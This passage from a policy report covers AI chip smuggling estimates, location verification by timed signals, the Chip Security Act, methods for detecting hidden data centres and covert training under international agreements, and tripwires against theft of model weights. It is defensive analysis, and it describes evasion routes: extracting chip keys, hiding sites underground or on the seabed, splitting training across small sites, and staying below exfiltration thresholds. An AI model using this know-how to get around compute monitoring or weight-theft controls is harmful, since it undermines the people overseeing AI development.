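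The main uncertainty is what share of diverted chips is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, which implies four diverted chips for every one detected. Its range of 10 to 80 per cent implies between ten and 1.25. The central figure relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite unlike chip smuggling. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as fearing that the bureau's catches are "just the tip of the iceberg".

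The count from known cases is also uncertain. Megaspeed and a case involving servers, charged in March 2026, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000, and no court has established the amount in either. Epoch AI could rely on a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global, but that case accounts for only 1,776 chips.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covered only 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Both ranges come from Epoch AI's comparison.

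| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

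An Nvidia spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent" and called it insignificant compared with the compute China already has. The Vanguard's report does not say what total the percentage refers to. If Nvidia meant the world's stock of chips, and those cases account for a quarter of the diversion, the true share would be up to 2 per cent, not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 3 per cent. The comparison with China's existing compute is harder to defend if smuggled chips make up a third of that compute.

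The chips' importance also depends on who holds them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates an estimated total of over 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. But a large training run needs many chips in one place, and one vendor quoted in the press said his customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

### Timing a signal

Location verification would let BIS check on a chip after its sale without sending anyone. The best-known version uses timed signals, or pings. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the basic idea, which works like this:

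1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the round trip took.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply *t* milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 km of the server.

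Suppose a licence places a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the server timing the chip's replies is there too. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away, so a signal would need at least 20 milliseconds to go there and back, and a reply after 10 milliseconds can't have come from there. A reply after 30 milliseconds is consistent with any distance up to 3,000 km, so the chip may be in China, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network.

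Cables take detours and network equipment gets busy, so even an honest holder's replies take longer than the minimum. A dishonest holder could also add delay on purpose. But no signal can travel faster than light, so delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but not that it is in a forbidden place. A regulator would have to require a fast enough reply from time to time, and require the owner to explain if none arrives. It would also need landmark servers reasonably close to where customers install chips. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

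Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of network delay. This is usually accurate enough to tell one country from another, but it would miss a chip that had gone to the wrong user across town. It also would not detect a remote customer using a chip that never moves.

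Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its signing key, after which a valid signature would no longer show where the chip is. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. These results are promising, but a regulator would need the method to work on millions of chips held by people who want it to fail.

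Chips can't reply to timed signals while they are in boxes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that these signals give little visibility during shipping and storage. A rule would need to set a deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery. Otherwise, the chip could disappear before anyone expected a reply.

### Signals, visits and signed statements

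In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of verifying chips' locations. It judged timed signals and physical inspections the two best methods and, in a cost-benefit analysis, found the signals more cost-effective. Its preferred system uses signals for most checks and adds a few inspections. A company can also attest, in a signed statement, that its chips are where they should be.

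| Method | Cost | Reliability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High, because staff must travel to each site | Good if inspectors test the hardware; a quick count can mislead | Visitors see the inside of the site |
| Company attestation | Cheap to sign, though an honest one needs a regular stocktake | Depends on the company's honesty and records | Little information leaves the company |
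| Timed signals | Low per chip once the servers are running | Proves nearness, as long as the chip's key is safe | Reveals the chip's identity and rough location |

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only signal scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even ten times that amount would be small compared with the billions of dollars at stake in the largest diversion cases.

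Signals also reveal missing chips sooner than inspections do. If an inspector visits once a year and chips are equally likely to go missing at any time, the average loss goes unnoticed for six months. A missed daily signal would reveal the loss within about a day, and the owner would then have to explain why the signal stopped. Most missed signals will have innocent causes, such as a broken network card, so someone still has to investigate. IAPS suggests using signals as the first check, followed by a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong. Video costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, especially with AI-generated footage.

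### How long two suspected schemes ran

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert Nvidia-based servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. The scheme began in about October 2023, 29 months before the charges, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS had already placed a hold on shipments to the buyer before the charges, according to Epoch AI, which doesn't give a date for the hold.

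Prosecutors say that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. They specifically allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Press reports often give the whole $2.5 billion as the amount diverted, which is more than prosecutors allege. Epoch AI models the amount as between half and all of that sum.

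At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million buys roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. A single owner who kept them together could have repeated GPT-4's training in well under a year. The alleged transfer took about three weeks, so even the 60-day deadline in the whistleblower bill would have come too late to interrupt it.

In December 2025, a Commerce officer went to inspect servers that prosecutors say were already in China, and found non-working stand-ins in their place. Switching on a random sample of the machines and checking the chips' identities would probably have exposed the substitution, which a simple count would not have done.

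Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. His plea establishes his own guilt but not the total diverted. Liaw, who has not pleaded guilty, and Chang, who is a fugitive, are presumed innocent. Super Micro is not a defendant. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme.

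The case against Megaspeed is much less advanced. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that they announced no charges. The departments' timeline, in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, begins with a Commerce investigation in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

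The authorities have not said when they think diversion began. Megaspeed was founded in 2023, so the diversion could have run for at most about two and a half years before the visit, and it may have continued afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If both accounts are right, the "no sell" list did not stop the supply.

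The alleged amounts differ widely. An October 2025 investigation put the diverted chips at about $2 billion, while El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Alice Huang helped send at least $7.5 billion worth to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, and Singapore's police opened a separate inquiry the same month. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

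### The Chip Security Act

The Megaspeed affair became a political scandal in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. It gave new momentum to the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress had introduced in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from that July, had these main provisions:

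- Exporters must secure advanced AI data-centre chips with a mechanism that verifies their location. This can be on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, timed signals, or another method the Commerce Department accepts.
- A licence holder with credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, is with the wrong user, or has suffered tampering must promptly tell BIS.
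- The department may check where chips are, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user.
- The department must study stronger mechanisms and report to Congress.

The draft appears to give the department a year to bring in the first two requirements. It does not define "promptly". The duty also falls on the licence holder, so it won't help much when the licence holder is part of the scheme.

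In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

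Nvidia's later actions make his account easier to believe. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence for Commerce Department audits. The software reports which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery and has created the post of chief compliance officer. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 processors, probably about 1 per cent of the world's stock or less based on Epoch AI's figures. The announcement shows that tracking cooperative customers is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence that Nvidia can track customers who intend to deceive it.

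The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate then put it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The White House had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported for Bloomberg that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include the bill in the final text. Eastland also heard that the bill had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. If the final version keeps the one-year deadline, the first requirements would apply from around the end of 2027.

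### Disabling a diverted chip

A chip that has moved to China keeps working after BIS finds out, and American officials cannot go there to collect it. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, overstates this provision when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

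Foster plans to go further and propose in 2027 that advanced chips need an operating licence, which each chip would have to verify before it could connect. If each licence lasted 30 days, a diverted chip would stop working within a month unless its holder could renew the licence or defeat the check. No one would have to find the chip first, so the slowest parts of the response would matter much less. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar scheme that would work offline.

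The same mechanism could disable chips that nobody has diverted. A software fault might do this, as might an attacker who stole the keys that authorise renewals. A cloud company abroad would depend on the US government's continued goodwill. Foreign buyers already worry about this. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia says its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. If customers agree, some may buy chips from a country that doesn't require licences. The licence check also raises the risk of key extraction, because anyone who defeated the check would gain a working chip.

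A longer licence would give operators more time to fix a fault before their chips stopped, but it would also let a smuggler use diverted chips for longer. Even in 30 days, the 29,000 H100-equivalents in the server case could do about 2,400 GPU-years of work, which may be comparable to GPT-4's training. Chips sold before such a scheme began would probably keep working, including the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI thinks are already in China.

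## Finding undeclared data centres and undeclared training

Whoever obtains diverted chips has to run them somewhere, which gives investigators another chance to detect them. They may find an undeclared data centre, or forbidden training inside a declared one. Investigators have to find an undeclared site from outside, through its heat, electricity use, deliveries and staff. At a declared site, the difficulty is establishing what the chips are doing.

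A site is undeclared only if someone has a duty to declare it. Most research on the subject assumes a future agreement between states that limits large training runs. No such agreement was in force in late 2026, so a government that suspected a rival could watch its sites from outside but had no right to enter them.

The researchers concentrate on hardware because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, the computing power that frontier training needs has doubled about every six months for a decade, and chips and buildings are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

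### How large a hidden project has to be

Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, ran 200,000 chips on about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts and 100,000 would draw about 150 megawatts.

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to need more than 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The example here is a run five times that size. Its length follows from a simple division:

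**training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)**

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and the run uses 40 per cent of that. Then 10,000 chips would take about four years to do the run's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would take about 145 days. Better algorithms shorten both times in proportion to the reduction in operations needed for the same result.

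| Operations needed | 10,000 chips (15 MW) | 100,000 chips (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 145 days |
| Half as many | 2 years | 72 days |
| A quarter | 1 year | 36 days |
| A tenth | 145 days | 14 days |

Algorithms can also improve during a run. If efficiency doubled every year and the operator could use each improvement at once, the four-year run would finish in just under two years. A half-trained model can't always benefit from a new method, so the run would probably take between two and four years.

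Newer chips also reduce the power a hidden site needs. Epoch AI's data centre profile *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, a hidden site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw about 4 megawatts instead of 15.

How small a site inspectors need to find depends on the rule they are enforcing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules, four of which set a firm limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development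 of superhuman AI. On the same assumptions as before, 100 chips could exceed that limit in under ten months, and 100,000 chips could exceed the highest limit in the same time.

### Finding a site nobody declared

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a satellite could photograph at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

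A test by Joshua Clymer is consistent with this reasoning. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four sites are very few to generalise from, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. In a country with a million buildings to check, a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

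Thermal images may reveal a data centre in an ordinary-looking building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared particularly promising because the heat is difficult to mask, but they list underground sites and concealed cooling as possible ways to evade detection. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines sites on the seabed and describes it as unclear whether one large enough for frontier training could feasibly be built.

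Satellite images work best when combined with other records. Epoch AI uses them with building permits and company statements, and includes planned sites once construction has begun, so it can list a large, unconcealed project well before the chips are running. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats images as one method among several. Images do not show who is using a site's chips. Even for the Omaha site, Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

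404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's public map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. A government could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public information. But the low coverage also shows that outsiders can miss a lot of computing power even when hardly anyone is trying to hide it.

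Electricity records can reveal a load that stays high day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in them. An operator could also run the chips more slowly for longer. This would not reduce total electricity use, but a 15-megawatt load is much easier to overlook than a 150-megawatt one.

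Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method at four sizes, on the assumption that nobody is hiding the site:

| H100-equivalents | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records | Documents and human sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 10,000 | Works | Works | Partly | Works |
| 1,000 | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 100 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |

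Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if the owner actively conceals the site, satellites, aircraft and electricity records will work only partly at a size of 100,000 and will fail at smaller sizes. No one has tested these judgements against a real hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining methods. Three independent methods that each had an even chance of finding a site would all miss it only one time in eight. In practice the methods are not independent, because one measure, such as putting the site underground, can defeat both satellites and aircraft.

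In chip accounting, investigators add up the AI chips that manufacturers have produced, subtract those they can locate and those known to be broken, and treat the remainder as possibly hidden. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

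Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner. Another 1.1 million belong to unidentified owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unidentified owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million untraced. The method is very sensitive to small errors, since 1 per cent of the total is about 200,000 chips, enough to finish the example run in 72 days.

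Human sources are useful because even a concealed site needs builders, electricians and engineers. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels for people who report such a site. They also suggest regular interviews in case the state blocks those channels. This method works less well if the workforce is small and loyal.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, could pick up the project's orders or its staff's conversations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states can do this without permission, but that third parties would find the results hard to check. A government that uses intercepts to accuse another may have to choose between convincing its allies and protecting its source.

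### Finding forbidden training at a declared site

An operator who declares a data centre can still lie about the work it does. With compute accounting, inspectors check whether the declared work explains all the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator would keep a register of what the chips did and inspectors would confirm the entries. Both sides would then check that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

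The example run would take about 350 million chip-hours. A site with 200,000 chips has about 1,750 million chip-hours in a year, so a forbidden run of that size would leave 20 per cent of the year's total unexplained. If inspectors can account for all but 5 per cent, the site would need four years to complete the run undetected. But if ten such sites each left 5 per cent unexplained and could work together, they would finish it in 145 days. An agreement would therefore need to limit the unexplained total for a whole country, and lower that limit as algorithms improve.

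Inspectors also need to know how much total work the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power use and comparing it with what the declared jobs should have needed. The comparison requires a reliable estimate of how much power a correctly declared job draws, which they list as an unsolved problem.

Network monitoring can help distinguish training a model from running one by how much data the chips send. In training, many chips compute changes to the weights and must share them. A full set of changes can be about as large as the weights themselves, whereas the answers sent to customers are mostly text. Egress limits that slow the theft of weights can therefore also slow training that shares these changes over the limited connection. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model the size of Mistral's Large 4 would take more than a day to send, as long as a stolen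 copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

A limit on communication between machines would be less effective against training methods that communicate less. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises this concern about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Much of that work consists of producing and scoring attempts, which resembles ordinary use of a model. A limit designed around older training methods might therefore barely affect much of modern training.

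Inspectors can catch false entries in the register by re-running some of the declared work, much as a developer can re-run a model's answers to look for stolen weights. Here, however, the operator does not want a foreign state to see its data or its model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way around this:

1. Simple devices on the site's network cables copy the traffic and calculate a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
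2. The inspecting state receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers at the site.
4. Those computers check the data against the fingerprints, re-run the work and test whether it follows the rules.
5. Each state uses its own equipment for the check, and only an agreed verdict leaves the site.

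Because the operator cannot rewrite the records afterwards and does not know which ones the other state will choose, a small random sample is likely to catch repeated cheating. The scheme fails if data can travel by an unmonitored route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that very small leaks are tolerable. At 5 kilobits a second, for example, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years.

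False alarms may be a larger practical problem. Under the working draft, the system would screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean several a day. Any mismatch could be a hardware fault or a treaty violation. A state could cheat and blame its hardware if every mismatch were excused as a fault, but the agreement would not last long if every mismatch were treated as cheating. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches but does not supply one.

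Physical inspections need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay in place. Inspectors could also switch off chips whose use they cannot check and confirm that they stay off, which is reliable but expensive for the owner. Inspectors could visit an undeclared site only if states had agreed beforehand on a right to demand such visits.

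All of these checks can expose secrets. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argues that every additional assurance may reveal something of strategic value. For instance, an analysis program good enough to spot forbidden training may also reveal a good deal about permitted work. But hiding more, the essay argues, leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more checks.

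### What the main studies claim

Wasil and colleagues offer the broadest catalogue, with ten methods in three groups. Satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need its permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting need special features in the chips. The study gives precedents for the methods, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of satellite images to check states' nuclear declarations. These precedents show that states can use the methods, but not that the methods would find an undeclared data centre. Wasil and colleagues also say that nobody has yet established how well some of the hardware methods work in practice.

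Baker and colleagues make a stronger claim. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, and think a full version of each could verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that copy network traffic
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. The claim covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover a container with 100 chips. The layers are also less independent for finding hidden sites than for checking declared ones. Sensors on declared chips help find hidden chips only indirectly, by making the count of declared chips more reliable. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the same staff.

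Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because several sites can train a model together, covert sites may be hard to find, chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and few companies supply them. The argument is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for existing ones, since the owner of a hidden chip is unlikely to report it. Governments therefore still need to search for sites.

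*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Algorithms may improve rapidly, training may work almost as well across many small sites as in one large one, and the rules may have to cover secret military work. Harack and colleagues still find that states could verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project, with existing hardware. They judge that states cannot today verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, which would include making and installing monitoring devices and building a data centre that both sides trust.

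Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and the Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both the Oxford report and the one with Thiergart. Because the studies share authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### What existed by late 2026

The tools for searching from outside are the most mature. Commercial satellites already provide images, Epoch AI updates its map regularly, and intelligence agencies have long experience with human sources and intercepts. Whistleblower programmes have worked in finance, where a 2016 case against Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement, but they have not had to work against a state hiding its own project.

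The components for monitoring inside data centres are more developed than the complete system. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use devices that copy network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built one that removes some kinds of hidden message from it. A system called Verde has obtained identical results from the same model on several types of Nvidia chip, which makes it easier to re-run work. The working draft notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft's design avoids this problem by having each state rely on its own equipment.

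The draft describes the complete system as a plan that still has to be criticised on paper before anyone tests attacks on it in a laboratory. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people were still planning small demonstrations. It says the work of developing demonstrations and a research community is still in its infancy and short of people and money. States that signed an agreement now would have to start with inspectors, cameras and chip counts.

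### Could a covert project stay hidden?

MIRI argues that a large covert project would be hard to hide under its proposed agreement. States would collect most existing chips into monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. A violator would need to hide chips, power, buildings and staff at the same time, while satellites, inspectors and informants looked for them. MIRI expects some chips to go unmonitored, and one of its researchers guesses that these would total between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

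That range covers very different situations, and other estimates go higher. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of discovery. The final column shows how long the example run would take if all the chips could work together.

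| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low end | 10,000 | 4 years |
| MIRI, high end | 500,000 | 29 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, rough upper bound | About 1 million | 14 days |
| Plan A research, median | 1.5 million | 10 days |

MIRI's estimate covers the chips that would remain after a long effort to collect them, while Koopmanschap and Barten's covers the chips that public records cannot trace now. A million chips in one place would draw about 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus's power use per chip, and any satellite analyst should notice a site that large. The larger stocks are therefore dangerous mainly if their owner can divide them among many sites and still use them for one project.

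Stockpiles are hardest to rule out at the beginning of an agreement, because a state could hide chips before the counting starts. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so many chips may already be missing from official records. Hidden stockpiles become less of a threat over time, since chips break and their owner cannot easily replace them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. A stockpile of 10,000 chips would need about that long for the example run, so it might be out of date before the run finished. A stockpile of 500,000 could complete dozens of such runs in the same period.

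Distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, raises a more serious objection. MIRI's agreement would require registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a violator might use many groups below that limit. It proposes also limiting each group's total memory, and estimates that this would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

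MIRI argues that with tens of thousands of sites, somebody would talk. For example, if each of 20,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported in a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 86 per cent. However, a report of one small site might not reveal the network, because the site's owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

A state might instead use fewer, larger sites. Scher and Thiergart mention sites with 5,000 chips. At Colossus's power use per chip, such a site would draw about 7.5 megawatts, which is below the range where satellites are reliable. The example run needs about 40,000 chip-years, or eight years of work by one such site. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of finding each site in any year, they would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one before the run ended, whether two sites ran for four years or twenty ran for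 145 days. If better algorithms cut the work to a tenth, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, and construction and chip deliveries would give defenders more opportunities before the run began. But as algorithms improve, a search that is adequate today could become inadequate even if the violator gets no better at hiding.

Supporters of Plan A claim, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The other 1 per cent of today's compute could still complete the example run in 72 days. This is less of a problem under Plan A than under MIRI's agreement, because Plan A lets monitored projects keep growing and so keeps the covert one behind. Under MIRI's halt, even a covert project that advances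 slowly can eventually take the lead.

Smaller experiments are the hardest to police. MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Most of this research could therefore continue under chip restrictions, and its results would shorten any later covert training run. MIRI proposes that inspectors check the code of every monitored training run above 10²² operations against a list of approved methods, which would make new ideas harder to test at scale. It also proposes monitoring the most important researchers. One MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate. MIRI has not yet settled how to define forbidden research, and it acknowledges that such research would be much harder to detect if AI systems could do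 it themselves.

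## Setting tripwires and agreeing the response in advance

Signals from logs, chips and satellites are useful only if somebody acts on them in time. Staff who have never discussed how to handle an unexplained download may spend the first hours of a theft finding out who has the authority to disconnect a server. A tripwire is an observable event, chosen in advance, that triggers a specified response. A pre-agreed response plan sets out who does what, on whose authority and by when. Together they can remove most of the time spent deciding how to respond, though they don't make the signals more accurate.

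### What makes a tripwire usable

"Report suspicious access to the weights" is a poor tripwire, because two sensible employees could disagree about whether anything suspicious has happened. A developer could write this instead: if any account or server reads more than 10 gigabytes of weights in a week outside a scheduled job, the security duty officer blocks its outgoing traffic within ten minutes, and keeps the block in place until two people from other teams have matched the reading to legitimate work. That rule has the six things a tripwire needs:

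- A signal that somebody can observe. Access logs record how much an account reads, whereas nothing records that its user intends to steal.
- A threshold. Ten gigabytes is a little less than the 13 gigabytes that Mistral's Large 4 might occupy under the most extreme compression estimate. A thief could still take 9 gigabytes a week, but the better-supported 151-gigabyte copy would then take about four months.
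- A named owner. This should be a post rather than a person, with a deputy and cover at night.
- A deadline, which should depend on how fast the loss proceeds. At 10 megabytes a second, 6 gigabytes leave in ten minutes. At 10 gigabits a second, 750 gigabytes leave, so a company with that connection would need a block that works without a human.
- An authorised action. The duty officer can block the traffic without phoning anyone first.
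- A rule for standing down. Without one, the block may last until frustrated researchers get the alarm switched off, or it may end because the person who set it off says everything is fine.

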